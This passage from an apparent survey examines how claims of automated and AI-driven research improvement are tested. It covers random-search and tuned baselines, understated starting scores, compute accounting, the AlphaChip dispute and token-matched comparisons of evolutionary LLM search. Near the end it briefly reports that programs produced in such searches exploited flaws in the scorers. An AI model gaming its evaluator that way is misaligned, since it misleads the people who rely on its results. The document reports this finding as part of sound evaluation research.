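The study covered two sizes of Qwen3.5, three Gemini models (2.5 Flash, 3.1 Flash-Lite and 3.1 Pro Preview) and Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models have overtaken all of them, and model strength matters for editing code. The 0.8B Qwen model made no progress as a code editor, scoring 0.9910, and Flash-Lite's scripts crashed in about nine out of ten trials.

The closest thing to a repeat with later models is *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026). It used Karpathy's script, but instead of seeking the lowest bits per byte, an agent had to keep bits per byte below 1.05 while minimizing one of nine quantities, such as the number of weights, the training time or the memory each user's request occupies. Each search could run up to 100 experiments. The study tested six agent harnesses with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, and ran TPE alongside the Opus 5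 group.

TPE came last in that group on all nine goals. The search for the smallest adequate model started from 50.3 million weights. TPE got down to 26.4 million, while the six harnesses reached between 13.2 and 17.8 million.

This does not overturn the earlier result because TPE again had a fixed list of hyperparameters. The agents shrank the model in ways those settings did not allow, such as running the same layer several times so that its weights count only once. The comparison is good evidence that being able to edit code helps when the goal rewards a different design. It provides little evidence about whether Opus 5 would beat TPE at choosing values for the same 14 settings, or at the original goal.

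*Auto-Research Arena* also includes a baseline better suited to judging a harness. Sequential Search keeps one program, tries one change at a time and adopts each change that improves the target. It came second overall with both models, ahead of several designs with teams of agents or evolving populations. AutoScientists, a multi-agent system, came first with Opus 5. With GPT-6 Astra, it finished well behind Sequential Search and used only 30 of its 100 experiments on average. Chen, Ge and colleagues include no search in which the model proposes changes without seeing earlier results, so the benefit of seeing those results is still unmeasured.

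A different approach is to let the language model operate a standard tuner. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues, 2026) does this with an agent called Sara. The tuner is a Bayesian optimizer, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses the model's predictions for untried settings, and the uncertainty of those predictions, to propose the next trial. Sara can accept the proposal, override it or change how the optimizer works. Sara did substantially better than Centaur. With no prior knowledge about the problem, it only matched standard Bayesian optimization. It pulled ahead when people gave it useful background in plain language, so that advantage came from information the standard tuner couldn't use.

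A good starting point can make a tuning method look better than it is. *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026) examined a language model that recommends settings for models trained on tabular data. The language model seemed to find good settings unusually fast, but it had started from a sensible default configuration. Classical search given the same default caught up within a few evaluations and then overtook it. The language model's own proposals added at most 0.4 percentage points on the measure that guided the search, and nothing measurable on held-out data.

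### Where search beats random choice

DARTS and ENAS could lead one to suspect that architecture search never does much better than chance. *NAS-Bench-101* (Ying, Klein and colleagues, 2019) made it possible to check this exactly for one small space of CIFAR-10 networks. The team trained all of the roughly 423,000 distinct designs in the space, three times at each of four training lengths, which took over 100 years of computing time on Google's TPU chips. A search method can now be tested on this space without training any networks, because the accuracy and training time of each architecture can be looked up in a table.

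Lookups take so little compute that Ying and colleagues could run every method 500 times. Three of them (an evolutionary method, SMAC and BOHB, which combines a statistical model with early stopping) began to outperform random search after about 25 architectures. They reached random search's final result about five times faster and kept improving. A reinforcement-learning method, from the same family as Zoph and Le's controller, also overtook random search but improved more slowly. With 500 runs per method, luck is no longer a plausible explanation for these leads.

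The full table also shows why a method that starts from a decent network and keeps altering it can move towards one of the best. Designs that differ by a few edits tend to have similar accuracy, and over a third of the space lies within six edits of a top design. Only about one random draw in 50,000 is among the top designs, so random search would need some 150,000 draws for a 95% chance of hitting one.

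TPE performed strongly on autoresearch but did no better than random search on this benchmark. Ying and colleagues had tuned the other methods' own settings but could not tune TPE's, because its software did not expose them. Lack of tuning may therefore explain part of the difference. The two results are still a good reason to test against more than one standard method.

The weight-sharing methods do not fit into such a table, since they never train candidates separately. Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested one directly against random search in *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* Their system, TuNAS, combines shared weights with a controller, much like ENAS. They used ImageNet instead of CIFAR-10, and three search spaces with roughly $10^{21}$, $10^{28}$ and $10^{43}$ architectures. The networks had to meet a target running time, so the random baseline drew only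 architectures within a millisecond of it. Fully training 50 of these took two to three times as much compute as one TuNAS search.

| Search space | TuNAS | Best of 50 random networks | Existing design |
|---|---|---|---|
| About $10^{21}$ architectures | 75.0% | 74.0% | 74.8% |
| About $10^{28}$ | 75.3% | 73.2% | 74.8% |
| About $10^{43}$ | 75.2% | 73.5% | 75.3% |

These are accuracies on the ImageNet test images, and the TuNAS figures are averages over five complete searches. TuNAS beats random search by one percentage point in the smallest search space and about two in the larger ones, which is many times the spread between searches. Drawing more random networks did not close the gap, and even the best of 250 trailed TuNAS by 0.7 to 1.7 points on the validation images.

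The larger search spaces contain more poor networks. A single random network averaged 74.1% accuracy on validation images in the smallest space and 71.7% in the largest, because people had already fixed many good choices in the smallest. Random search benefits most from a careful human choice of search space, which is one reason random search came so close to the specialized methods on the DARTS spaces.

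TuNAS beat a weaker random-search baseline than Li and Talwalkar's, because Bender and colleagues trained every random network for 90 epochs, without early stopping or weight sharing. Beating random search by two points also was not a large improvement over existing designs. In the largest space, TuNAS only equalled MobileNetV3, the network around which the researchers had built that space.

### Choosing a baseline and reading a tie

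A good random baseline differs from the method under test only in how it chooses the next candidate. Both should have the same search space, starting point, scoring, total computing time and shortcuts for judging candidates. If the new method stops bad runs early, random search should too. Li and Talwalkar suggest reporting the result as a "multiple of random search", meaning how much more computing random search would need to do equally well. On NAS-Bench-101 that multiple was at least five for the best methods, which is more informative than a difference of a few tenths of a percent.

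The comparison should include at least two standard tuners. TPE and an evolutionary method such as CMA-ES are free and take little work to set up, and on autoresearch they were much harder to beat than random search.

Random search has no obvious equivalent when the improver edits code. Most random changes break a program, so beating them would prove little. The closest equivalent is independent sampling, in which the same language model writes many programs without seeing earlier results and the scorer keeps the best. A loop like Sequential Search is the next stronger baseline. If an elaborate harness does no better than either with the same model and budget, its added complexity is not justified on that task. Running TPE on the script's numerical settings is also worthwhile, because it shows how much of the gain ordinary tuning would have produced.

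When a method ties with random search, its way of choosing candidates made no detectable difference in that search space at that budget. The improvement may still be real. A training script can be faster no matter how it was found, and a search space where random sampling easily finds good designs is also a contribution. But for a claim of self-improvement, a tie removes the main reason to credit the AI's judgement.

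The tie may also reflect the task more than the method. On the easiest of Bergstra and Bengio's datasets, four or eight random draws often did as well as much larger searches, so no method could have shown an advantage there. The same method might beat random search in a larger search space, as TuNAS did, or with a smaller budget that gives random search less time to catch up.

Finally, the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference. With three runs per method and a standard deviation of 0.002, which is typical of the autoresearch results, two methods would have to differ by about 0.0045 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. That is almost a third of TPE's gain over the default settings.

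## Giving the older method the same tuning effort

A lack of tuning may have held TPE back on NAS-Bench-101, and it can do the same to any older method. Researchers may adjust a new method for months, then run the older one once, with settings chosen for a different model. The new method can then win without being better, because the comparison also measures the tuning.

### Older networks, tuned again

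*On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) compared three designs under one protocol: the LSTM, a recurrent cell from 1997; the recurrent highway network, a human design from 2016; and the cell that Zoph and Le's controller had found. Each design got the same number of weights and the same choice of techniques against overfitting. An automatic tuner picked the learning rate and a few other settings separately for each design, which took about 1,500 trials for one of the LSTMs.

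These are the perplexities on Penn Treebank for models with about 24 million weights (lower is better):

| Design | Earlier published result | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 78.4 (from 2014) | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| Zoph and Le's cell | 64.0 | 59.7 |

In the published figures, the LSTM was 14 points behind Zoph and Le's cell. After tuning, it was 1.4 points ahead, and Melis and colleagues judged from repeated training runs that a gap of 1.0 is reliable. However, their best LSTM had four layers and the searched cell had one. A one-layer LSTM scored 59.5, so the two designs tie at equal depth. On Wikitext-2, a larger collection of text, the one-layer LSTM was clearly better, scoring 65.9 to the searched cell's 69.8.

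Tuning accounts for only part of the drop from 78.4. The 2014 LSTM also lacked some newer techniques, such as using one table of word vectors for both input and output. When Melis and colleagues removed that technique from their best LSTM, its perplexity rose from 58.3 to 63.2. Equal effort therefore has to include giving the older method any general improvement that it could also use.

Settings also don't carry over well from one task to another. The one-layer LSTM scored 76.3 on Wikitext-2 with settings tuned for Penn Treebank, and 65.9 with settings tuned for Wikitext-2. That difference is larger than the one between the best and worst of the three designs.

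### The expected best score after n trials

A single score for each method hides how much tuning went into it. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting a curve instead, which gives the best validation score to expect after $n$ random trials. It needs no extra experiments, because the scores from one random search are enough to estimate it:

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[V_n^*]=\sum_v v\,\left(\hat{P}(V\le v)^n-\hat{P}(V<v)^n\right).$$

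Here $V_n^*$ is the best of $n$ scores, and $\hat{P}(V\le v)$ is the fraction of trials that scored $v$ or less. The bracketed term is the probability that the best of $n$ draws is exactly $v$, which happens when all the draws are at most $v$ but not all are below $v$.

Suppose that a new method scored 76, 77, 78 and 79 in four random trials, and an older one scored 60, 68, 76 and 84. The older method is more sensitive to its settings. The best of two draws from its scores is 84 with probability $1-(3/4)^2=7/16$, 76 with probability 5/16, 68 with probability 3/16 and 60 with probability 1/16, which gives an average of 77.0. The same calculation for other values of $n$ gives:

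| Trials | New method | Older method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.5 | 72.0 |
| 2 | 78.1 | 77.0 |
| 3 | 78.4 | 79.5 |
| 4 | 78.6 | 80.9 |

The ranking reverses at the third trial. Researchers who gave the new method four trials and the older one a single trial could expect the new method to win by 6.6 points, but with four trials each, they could expect it to lose by 2.3 points.

Tang, Lee and colleagues showed in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) that this estimate is biased and tends to be too low, because the formula can draw the same trial twice, which wastes a draw. Averaging over pairs of different trials removes the bias. The expected best of two then becomes 78.7 for the older method and 78.3 for the new one, so in this example the reversal comes one trial earlier. Four trials are too few for either version to be reliable. Both versions assume independent random draws, so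 they don't apply to the trials of TPE or of an agent that learns from its earlier results.

Dodge and colleagues found that which of two models scored better depended on the tuning budget. They ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression and a convolutional network on sorting sentences into five grades of sentiment. Logistic regression, the simpler model, had the higher expected score for budgets of up to about 10 trials, and the network was ahead after that. They also revisited a published comparison of four models for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The simplest baseline needed about 2 trials to reach its published score, and the newly proposed model needed about 20. All four models exceeded their published scores with more tuning.

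Giving both methods the same number of trials is still not always fair. People who have used a method for years know which ranges to search, and a trial of one method may take far more compute than a trial of another. Dodge and colleagues therefore suggest accepting the result when the method with the smaller tuning budget wins, because giving it more would not change the conclusion. If the method with the larger budget wins, the budget may be the reason. Readers need to know the budgets to apply this rule, but only 10% of the fifty language-processing papers from 2018 that Dodge and colleagues sampled reported the number of trials.

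### Training speedups that shrank

An optimizer is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights. Most developers of language models use one called AdamW. A faster optimizer would reach the same result with less computation, so it is a natural thing for an AI system to search for.

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) examined claims that newer optimizers train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Several of the papers behind these claims ran AdamW with a learning rate taken from the GPT-3 recipe. On a model with about 100 million weights, tuning only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast. An AI system that started from the same recipe could report a twofold gain by tuning the learning rate, without inventing a new method.

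Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW and ten rival optimizers with equal care. On models of 130 to 520 million weights, they changed one hyperparameter at a time, kept any change that clearly lowered the validation loss, and repeated this until no change helped. They defined a rival's speedup as the number of tokens AdamW would need to reach the rival's loss, divided by the number the rival used. If AdamW needs 14 billion tokens and the rival needs 10 billion, the speedup is 1.4.

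No rival's advantage over AdamW exceeded about 1.4. The advantage of Muon, the best-known rival, shrank to about 1.1 at 1.2 billion weights. At that size Muon no longer raised the average score on standard tests, which was 67.0% for Muon and 67.2% for AdamW. The claim that held up best was the 1.4 reported for the optimizer Soap, whose developers had tuned AdamW separately.

Running every optimizer at the same settings would also have been unfair, because the best settings differ between optimizers. Weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero, works best at about 0.1 for AdamW but at about 0.6 for Lion, another optimizer in the comparison.

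The new method can also get too little tuning. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, worked out how the learning rate and weight decay should change as a model grows. With those rules, Muon and two similar optimizers stayed close to 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW on models with 190 million to 1.4 billion weights. With incorrect rules, the advantage quickly disappeared as the models grew.

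This may explain part of the decline that Wen and colleagues found. They extrapolated the settings for their largest models from smaller ones, and they describe checking the extrapolation with a full search only for AdamW, so Muon's settings may have been further from the best ones. A small tuning error is enough to matter, because Qiu and colleagues estimate that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in computation. The two studies also used different text and different amounts of it, so the disagreement about larger models remains open, although neither study supports a speedup of 2.

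### Understated starting scores

When a model improves through further training, the baseline is the same model before that training. Its score depends on the prompt, the randomness allowed in its answers (the temperature), the maximum answer length and the method used to extract the final answer. If these choices suit the starting model badly, training may teach it little more than the expected answer format, and the higher score will still look like better reasoning.

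Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for language models. In this kind of training, a model practises on problems and gets rewards for its answers. Most of the seven papers reported scores for the models before training that were well below what the models' developers or independent evaluators had measured. In several cases, the original model, when measured properly, scored higher than the trained one.

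One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that rewards for correct answers added 28.8 points to a model called Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The starting score was about 49%. An independent evaluation put the same untrained model at 64.3%, and measured from there the gain would be about 13.5 points. (The paper's gain from random rewards, 21.4 points, would fall to about 6.)

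This subtraction isn't conclusive, because a better test procedure might also have raised the scores after training. Chandak and colleagues compared published figures and did not test the trained models, so they showed only that the papers leave the size of the gains unknown. To measure the gains, someone has to use the same procedure to test the model before and after training.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) did this for a large group of models in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, which is also the source of the 64.3% figure. They tuned the temperature and a related setting for each method, because temperature alone could change a score by up to 15 points. The table gives the percentage of problems solved before and after reinforcement learning. AIME is an American mathematics competition with 30 problems in each set, and the AIME scores are averages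 over ten runs.

| Trained model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | 28.7 → 29.7 | 22.3 → 24.7 | 84.9 → 84.2 |
| DeepScaleR | 28.7 → 37.0 | 22.3 → 30.3 | 84.9 → 87.8 |
| Oat-Zero 7B | 20.7 → 28.0 | 8.7 → 8.8 | 64.3 → 79.4 |
| Open Reasoner Zero 7B | 3.3 → 19.7 | 0.0 → 15.7 | 64.6 → 83.9 |

Open-RS's developers had reported gains of 10 to 15%. On AIME 2024, Hochlehnert and colleagues measured gains of 0.2, 2.6 and 1.0 points for the three versions, but single runs of the same model typically differed by five points or more. DeepScaleR, which started from the same base model as Open-RS, still showed a clear improvement on both AIME sets.

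Oat-Zero's gain on MATH-500 is also real, but it depends on the baseline. Qwen's developers had released an instruction-tuned version of the same model that scored 82.9%, above Oat-Zero's 79.4%. Open Reasoner Zero beat the corresponding instruction-tuned Qwen model on five of the six tests in the study.

Several models that learned from worked solutions also kept large gains. OpenThinker scored 88.3% on MATH-500, up from 77.1%. Those solutions came from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, so the gain is not evidence that a model can improve by itself.

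### How much slack the starting code had

The starting point matters in the same way when an AI speeds up a program. In Anthropic's test, the average speedup AI achieved on a small model's training code rose from about 3 times to about 52 times in a year. Anthropic warns that these multiples depend heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and cautions against reading them as speedups of real training.

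Suppose the starting code takes 52 minutes and Claude Mythos Preview gets it down to one minute, a 52-fold speedup. If an engineer had first brought the starting time down to 13 minutes by removing some obvious waste, the same final program would count as a 13-fold speedup.

The comparison between models is more informative because they all started with the same code. With a threefold speedup, Claude Opus 4's version would take about 17 minutes, compared with one minute for Mythos Preview's. The starting time cancels out of that ratio, so the test is good evidence that the newer model is much better at this task. The size of the ratio still depends on the task, because both models would have had similar results on a program with little left to improve.

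Anthropic's human reference point, a 4x speedup in four to eight hours, is useful but has a time limit. The equivalent of a fully tuned baseline would be the fastest version that specialists have produced with no time limit, reported along with the time and computing power that Claude used.

### The AlphaChip dispute

AlphaChip is Google's system for macro placement, the step in chip design that positions large blocks such as memory. It uses reinforcement learning to place the blocks one at a time, and after the last one it receives a reward based on a proxy cost, which combines estimates of wire length, density and congestion. In a 2021 paper in *Nature*, its developers reported that in under six hours it produced layouts as good as or better than those of human experts. They also reported that its layouts were better than those from two older methods, an academic program called RePlAce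 and simulated annealing. Simulated annealing makes random changes to a layout and accepts fewer and fewer of the harmful ones as it runs. Google has used AlphaChip for its TPUs, the chips that run much of its AI work, so better layouts could help AI development.

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) reported that simulated annealing and human experts did better than AlphaChip. Goldie and Mirhoseini, two of AlphaChip's lead developers, and Google's Jeff Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the critics had not run AlphaChip properly. The critics then repeated and extended their tests in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which describes the situation as of November 2025.

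| Google's objection to the 2023 test | What the updated test did |
|---|---|
| No pre-training on other chip designs | Started from the pre-trained model that Google released in August 2024 |
| 26 processes collecting experience, against 512 in *Nature* | Used 256 |
| 8 graphics processors, against 16 | Kept 8, with the same batch size as in *Nature* |
| Training stopped too early | Ran 400 rounds, twice the suggested number |
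| Older chip technology (45 and 12 nanometres) | Added designs at 7 nanometres |

The critics also strengthened simulated annealing. It now runs eighty copies in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the rest with copies of the best eight. Across nine test cases, annealing had a lower proxy cost than the pre-trained AlphaChip in six and shorter wires in seven. AlphaChip did better in six of the nine on total negative slack, which measures how far signals miss their timing targets. On the larger designs, human experts beat AlphaChip on the final chip measurements in five of six cases.

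Google was right that pre-training matters. On one large design, AlphaChip had a proxy cost of 1.280 when it learned from scratch and 1.108 with pre-training, compared with 1.175 for annealing. AlphaChip therefore beat annealing on that measure only with pre-training. But leaving out pre-training did not change which method won on most of the other measures, so the updated test largely answers the objection.

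The two sides also disagree about initial placements. Before AlphaChip ran, Google used a rough layout from an earlier design step to balance the groups of small cells that fill the space around the large blocks. The critics suspected that this gave AlphaChip an advantage, and found that it did worse when they replaced the rough layout with one with every component in the same corner. Goldie and colleagues object that this produced useless groups of cells, and say that AlphaChip is never given the rough layout. When they skipped the balancing step on a TPU block, the wire length fell from 5,176 to 5,133 and the timing got slightly worse. This is reasonable evidence against the suspicion, though each side tested only one block.

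An internal Google study in 2022 also claimed that well-implemented annealing beat AlphaChip. Goldie and colleagues reply that a review committee at Google found the study's conclusions unsupported, and that they gave the committee scripts with which AlphaChip beat the study's annealing baseline.

*Nature* investigated the 2021 paper, put it through a second peer review and published an addendum in September 2024 that upheld it. Google reports that it used AlphaChip's layouts for 10 blocks of one TPU generation, 15 of the next and 25 of the one after that. Its chip designers have little reason to accept inferior layouts, so this is good evidence that AlphaChip is useful to them. It doesn't show whether the strengthened annealing would have done as well on the same blocks.

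Each side says the other has withheld material. Goldie and colleagues say they asked more than ten times for the circuit descriptions behind the 2023 results. Cheng and colleagues have since published their test cases and scripts, and say Google's data and code are still not fully available. Research on the method continues. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) credits AlphaChip as the first to treat macro placement as a reinforcement-learning problem, but notes that it learns inefficiently from its trials.

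Google could settle the question by repeating a test from May 2020 with the strengthened annealing included. In that test, its engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks without knowing which method had produced them. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool by 13 blocks to 4 and another by 15 to 1, with ties on the rest.

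## Counting all the compute on both sides

Tuning is only one use of compute that a comparison can leave out. A search also uses compute to test candidates that fail, to score results and, if a language model proposes the changes, to run that model. When a comparison includes this compute for one method but not the other, the method whose compute was left out may win only because it used more.

A full account has these entries:

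- the search itself, including every candidate that lost
- failed and abandoned runs, from crashed trials to whole searches that the researchers gave up on
- tuning before the reported run, such as trying out several settings of the search method
- scoring, which may mean running a program for a second or training a network for hours
- the improver's own inference, which is the computation a language model uses to write its proposals (the autoresearch comparison left this out)
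- final training of the winner at full size, with any repeats

In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) compared the compute needed to train a model once with the compute used to develop it. They used the logs of a language-processing model they had published the year before. Training it once took 120 GPU-hours. Developing it took 9,998 GPU-days, about 2,000 times as much, spread over six months or so and 4,789 training jobs, some of which crashed within minutes. Renting that compute would have cost $103,000 to $350,000, against $52 to $175 for the single run. People ran this project with ordinary grid searches, so the development compute should be counted for human-designed baselines as well as for automated methods.

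### The falling cost of architecture search

The early architecture searches used a lot of compute because they trained thousands of networks separately. One of them, described in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018), produced AmoebaNet using an evolutionary rule that favoured recent designs over old ones. Real and colleagues also ran evolution and reinforcement learning on the same hardware, and found that evolution got good results sooner, especially early in the search.

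| Search on CIFAR-10 | What the figure covers | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | 800 GPUs for 28 days | 22,400 |
| NASNet | 500 GPUs for 4 days | 2,000 |
| AmoebaNet | Search, as published | 3,150 |
| ENAS | One search, as published | 0.5 |
| ENAS, rerun by the DARTS team | Repeated searching and choosing the winner | 6 |
| DARTS | Four searches and choosing the winner | 5 |

Even the units in this literature need checking. Zoph and colleagues report the compute for the two oldest searches as 22,400 and 2,000 "GPU-hours", but 800 GPUs running for 28 days is 22,400 GPU-days, which is 24 times as much. *A Survey on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) also reports AmoebaNet's 3,150 in GPU-hours, while Li and Talwalkar list it in GPU-days. Zoph and Le used Nvidia K40 GPUs, while the NASNet team used faster P100s, so the drop from 22,400 to 2,000 overstates how much more efficient the search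 became.

Weight sharing cut the compute for a search from thousands of GPU-days to a handful. Fully training one CIFAR-10 candidate takes about four GPU-hours. When candidates share one set of weights, scoring another one takes only a quick test. Li and Talwalkar put the average time in their own weight-sharing search at 0.8 minutes per candidate, including the shared training, which is 300 times less.

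A single search with shared weights is unreliable, so researchers run several and keep the best. When the DARTS team ran ENAS, they spent four GPU-days on searching and two on choosing the winner, and got about the same accuracy as Pham and colleagues had. Pham and colleagues had claimed that ENAS used more than 1,000 times less compute than earlier searches. Counting all six GPU-days, it still used about 330 times less than NASNet.

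Liu and colleagues state what their DARTS figures omit. On CIFAR-10, final training took another 1.5 GPU-days. On Penn Treebank, they list one GPU-day for search, which excludes one for choosing the winner and three for final training, so the whole process took five.

### The Evolved Transformer estimate

Outsiders can also badly overestimate how much compute a search used. The best-known case concerns the Evolved Transformer, a variant of the Transformer (the design behind most language models) that Google researchers found by architecture search. They tried 15,000 candidates, stopped more than 13,000 of them early, and used 979 million training steps in total.

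Strubell and colleagues wanted to know what such a search would cost on ordinary graphics cards. The large version of the Transformer takes 84 hours to train for 300,000 steps on eight P100s, so they calculated

$$979{,}000{,}000\times\frac{84\text{ hours}}{300{,}000}\approx 274{,}120\text{ hours on eight GPUs}.$$

From this they estimated 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide and a cloud bill of between $0.9 million and $3.2 million.

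Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) explain in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* that Google's search used candidates based on a smaller Transformer, not the large version, which cut the compute per step by a factor of 2.3. Each step also processed an eighth as much text, so one GPU could do the work of eight. Together these two differences made the estimate 18.7 times too high.

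Patterson and colleagues put the actual emissions at 3.2 tonnes, 1/88 of the estimate. The remaining factor of about five comes from Google's more efficient chips and data centre. This factor is not an error in the estimate, because Strubell and colleagues set out to describe an average American data centre.

Some of the researchers who wrote the correction had run the search themselves, which gave them the measurements but also a reason to prefer a low figure. The original paper nevertheless supports their correction. Besides the GPU estimate, Strubell and colleagues had estimated how long the search would take on Google's TPU chips, this time using the speed of the smaller model. They got 32,623 hours, almost exactly the 32,633 that Patterson and colleagues report, at a price of $44,055 to $146,848. Their paper therefore contained two prices for the same search that differed by a factor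 of more than 20.

Patterson and colleagues concede that the Evolved Transformer paper scattered the necessary details over several subsections. Newspapers then added another error by presenting the energy used for the search as the energy used to train one model. People who run a search can prevent these errors by publishing the chip type, the number of chips, the hours and the measured energy.

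### When a search pays for itself

Strubell and colleagues objected that the Evolved Transformer search had raised the best translation score by only 0.1 points on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. The usual reply is that a laboratory pays for a search once and can use the result many times. Suppose that a search costs $C$, and that each later use of its result costs $b$ instead of $a$. It has paid for itself after

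$$n=\frac{C}{a-b}$$

uses. The Evolved Transformer search used 7,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity. On the same chips, the new design cut the energy for training a translation model of equal accuracy from 40 to 30 kilowatt-hours, so the search breaks even after 750 such training runs.

One very large training run can also be enough to make up for the energy used in a search. Google used the Evolved Transformer in its chatbot Meena, whose training took 232,000 kilowatt-hours. Patterson and colleagues estimate that this saved 48.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about 15 times what the search had emitted. Their figure implies that the ordinary Transformer would have needed about 50% more energy for Meena. For translation it needed only a third more, but even at that rate the saving on Meena would have been about ten times the search's emissions.

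According to *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022), the Evolved Transformer is about 1.3 times as fast as the original Transformer at equal quality, and Primer, a 2021 design found by a later search, is 4.2 times as fast. The appendix of *Primer* (2021) reports that its search took 1,145.8 days on a TPU v2 chip, compared with 1,360 for the Evolved Transformer. The same appendix covers two large training runs that, by its power figures, used about 53,000 kilowatt-hours, nearly nine times as much as the search, so testing a design at full size can be the largest part of the total.

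Reusing a design many times can save enough compute to justify a compute-heavy search, but it doesn't show that the search method was good at choosing candidates. Random search would have led to the same savings if it had found the same design, and it might have used less compute to find it.

### Did VeLO earn back its training?

Only repeated use can justify the compute spent training VeLO, a learned optimizer from 2022. VeLO is a neural network that replaces the usual hand-written formula. Researchers at Google trained it on thousands of machine-learning tasks, using over 4,000 TPU-months of compute. They reported that it needed no tuning. On half of the tasks in their own test suite, it was at least four times as fast as Adam with a tuned learning rate. Adam is a standard optimizer and the forerunner of AdamW.

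If VeLO made every training run four times as fast, each run would use a quarter of the compute. VeLO would then recover the compute used to train it over runs that would otherwise take about 5,300 TPU-months in total. With a speedup of 1.1 times, that total rises to 44,000 TPU-months. With no speedup, VeLO never recovers its training compute.

*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) tested VeLO on four tasks from a benchmark by the industry group MLCommons: classifying images, predicting clicks on advertisements, reconstructing medical scans and predicting properties of molecules. It compared VeLO with five ordinary optimizers at default settings, measuring how long each took to reach a fixed target on each task. An optimizer scores 1 if it was the fastest on all four tasks and 0 if it reached none of the targets in time.

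| Optimizer | Targets on training data | Targets on validation data |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| NAdamW | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| NAdam | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| VeLO | 0.19 | 0.71 |

On training data, which VeLO's developers had trained it to fit, VeLO reached one of four targets, while Adam reached all four sooner than any rival. On validation data, VeLO did best, reaching three targets, while no ordinary optimizer reached more than two. Rezk and colleagues suspect that this was partly an accident, because some of these models get worse on new data if they are trained too long, and VeLO is slower per step, so it takes fewer steps in the time allowed.

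The baselines were not tuned, which makes VeLO's loss on the training targets more convincing and its win on the validation targets less convincing. VeLO also needs a setting of its own, the number of training steps, which the user must supply in advance. When Rezk and colleagues lowered that number by a quarter, VeLO reached the training target for advertisements, which it had missed before, but no longer reached the one for molecules.

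Four tasks are too few to estimate VeLO's average saving, so the test can't show that the 4,000 TPU-months were wasted, but it does show that we shouldn't assume a fourfold speedup when applying the break-even formula to new tasks.

### Comparing evolutionary search by tokens

To show that evolution helps, papers on evolutionary search with language models usually compare it with independent sampling from the same model, allowing both sides the same number of proposals (candidate programs). Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* that the two sides then use very different amounts of compute.

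Oved and colleagues replayed the logs of 600 runs, all with the model GPT-5 mini. The runs covered three search methods: OpenEvolve, EvoX (which also evolves its own rule for selecting programs) and AdaEvolve (which adapts its search as it goes). Each method had 40 runs on each of five tasks, with 200 rounds per run. The two mathematical tasks are to pack circles into a square and to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible (the Heilbronn problem). The other three are to schedule database transactions, to plan cheap data transfers between cloud regions (Cloudcast) and to schedule requests to language models (PRISM). For comparison, they drew 8,000 independent samples per task.

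OpenEvolve used about 23,000 tokens per proposal, EvoX 27,000 and AdaEvolve 34,000, averaged over the tasks. On individual tasks, the figure ranged from roughly 16,000 to 39,000. An independent sample used only about 4,000 to 6,000 tokens, because its prompt contains just the task description. A proposal's prompt also contains the program to be edited and some earlier ones, which grow as the search goes on. Retries and extra calls that steer the search also add tokens.

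A run of 200 proposals at 23,000 tokens each uses 4.6 million tokens. At 5,000 tokens per sample, that is enough for 920 independent samples, but a comparison that matches the number of proposals allows only 200. If one sample in 500 is a good enough program, 200 samples have a 33% chance of including one, and 920 have an 84% chance.

Oved and colleagues therefore plotted the best score so far against the number of tokens used. They also removed programs that exploited flaws in the scorers. The table shows evolution's lead over sampling as a range across the three methods.

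| Task | Cost of a proposal, in samples | Lead at equal proposals | Lead at equal tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn | 6.0 | 31 to 33% | 23 to 28% |
| Cloudcast | 5.8 | 2 to 6% | −1 to 5% |
| Circle packing | 4.6 | 2 to 4% | 1 to 4% |
| Transaction scheduling | 7.2 | 3 to 4% | 2 to 4% |
| PRISM | 4.8 | under 1% | under 1% |

When both sides used the same number of tokens, evolution led by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and method. The other three were all on the Heilbronn problem, where evolution kept a lead of 23 to 28%. Oved and colleagues suggest that editing a good program keeps producing gains on this problem, while a fresh attempt works nearly as well on the others.

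They conclude that the advantage of evolution "largely vanishes", but the switch from counting proposals to counting tokens explains little of this. It cut the average lead only from 9% to 7%, and 11 of the 15 combinations were already within 5% at equal proposals. Removing the scorer exploits made a much bigger difference. The extra samples helped little because sampling had almost stopped improving. Doubling the number of samples at the end of the test did not raise the best score on circle packing and raised it by at most 3.6% elsewhere.

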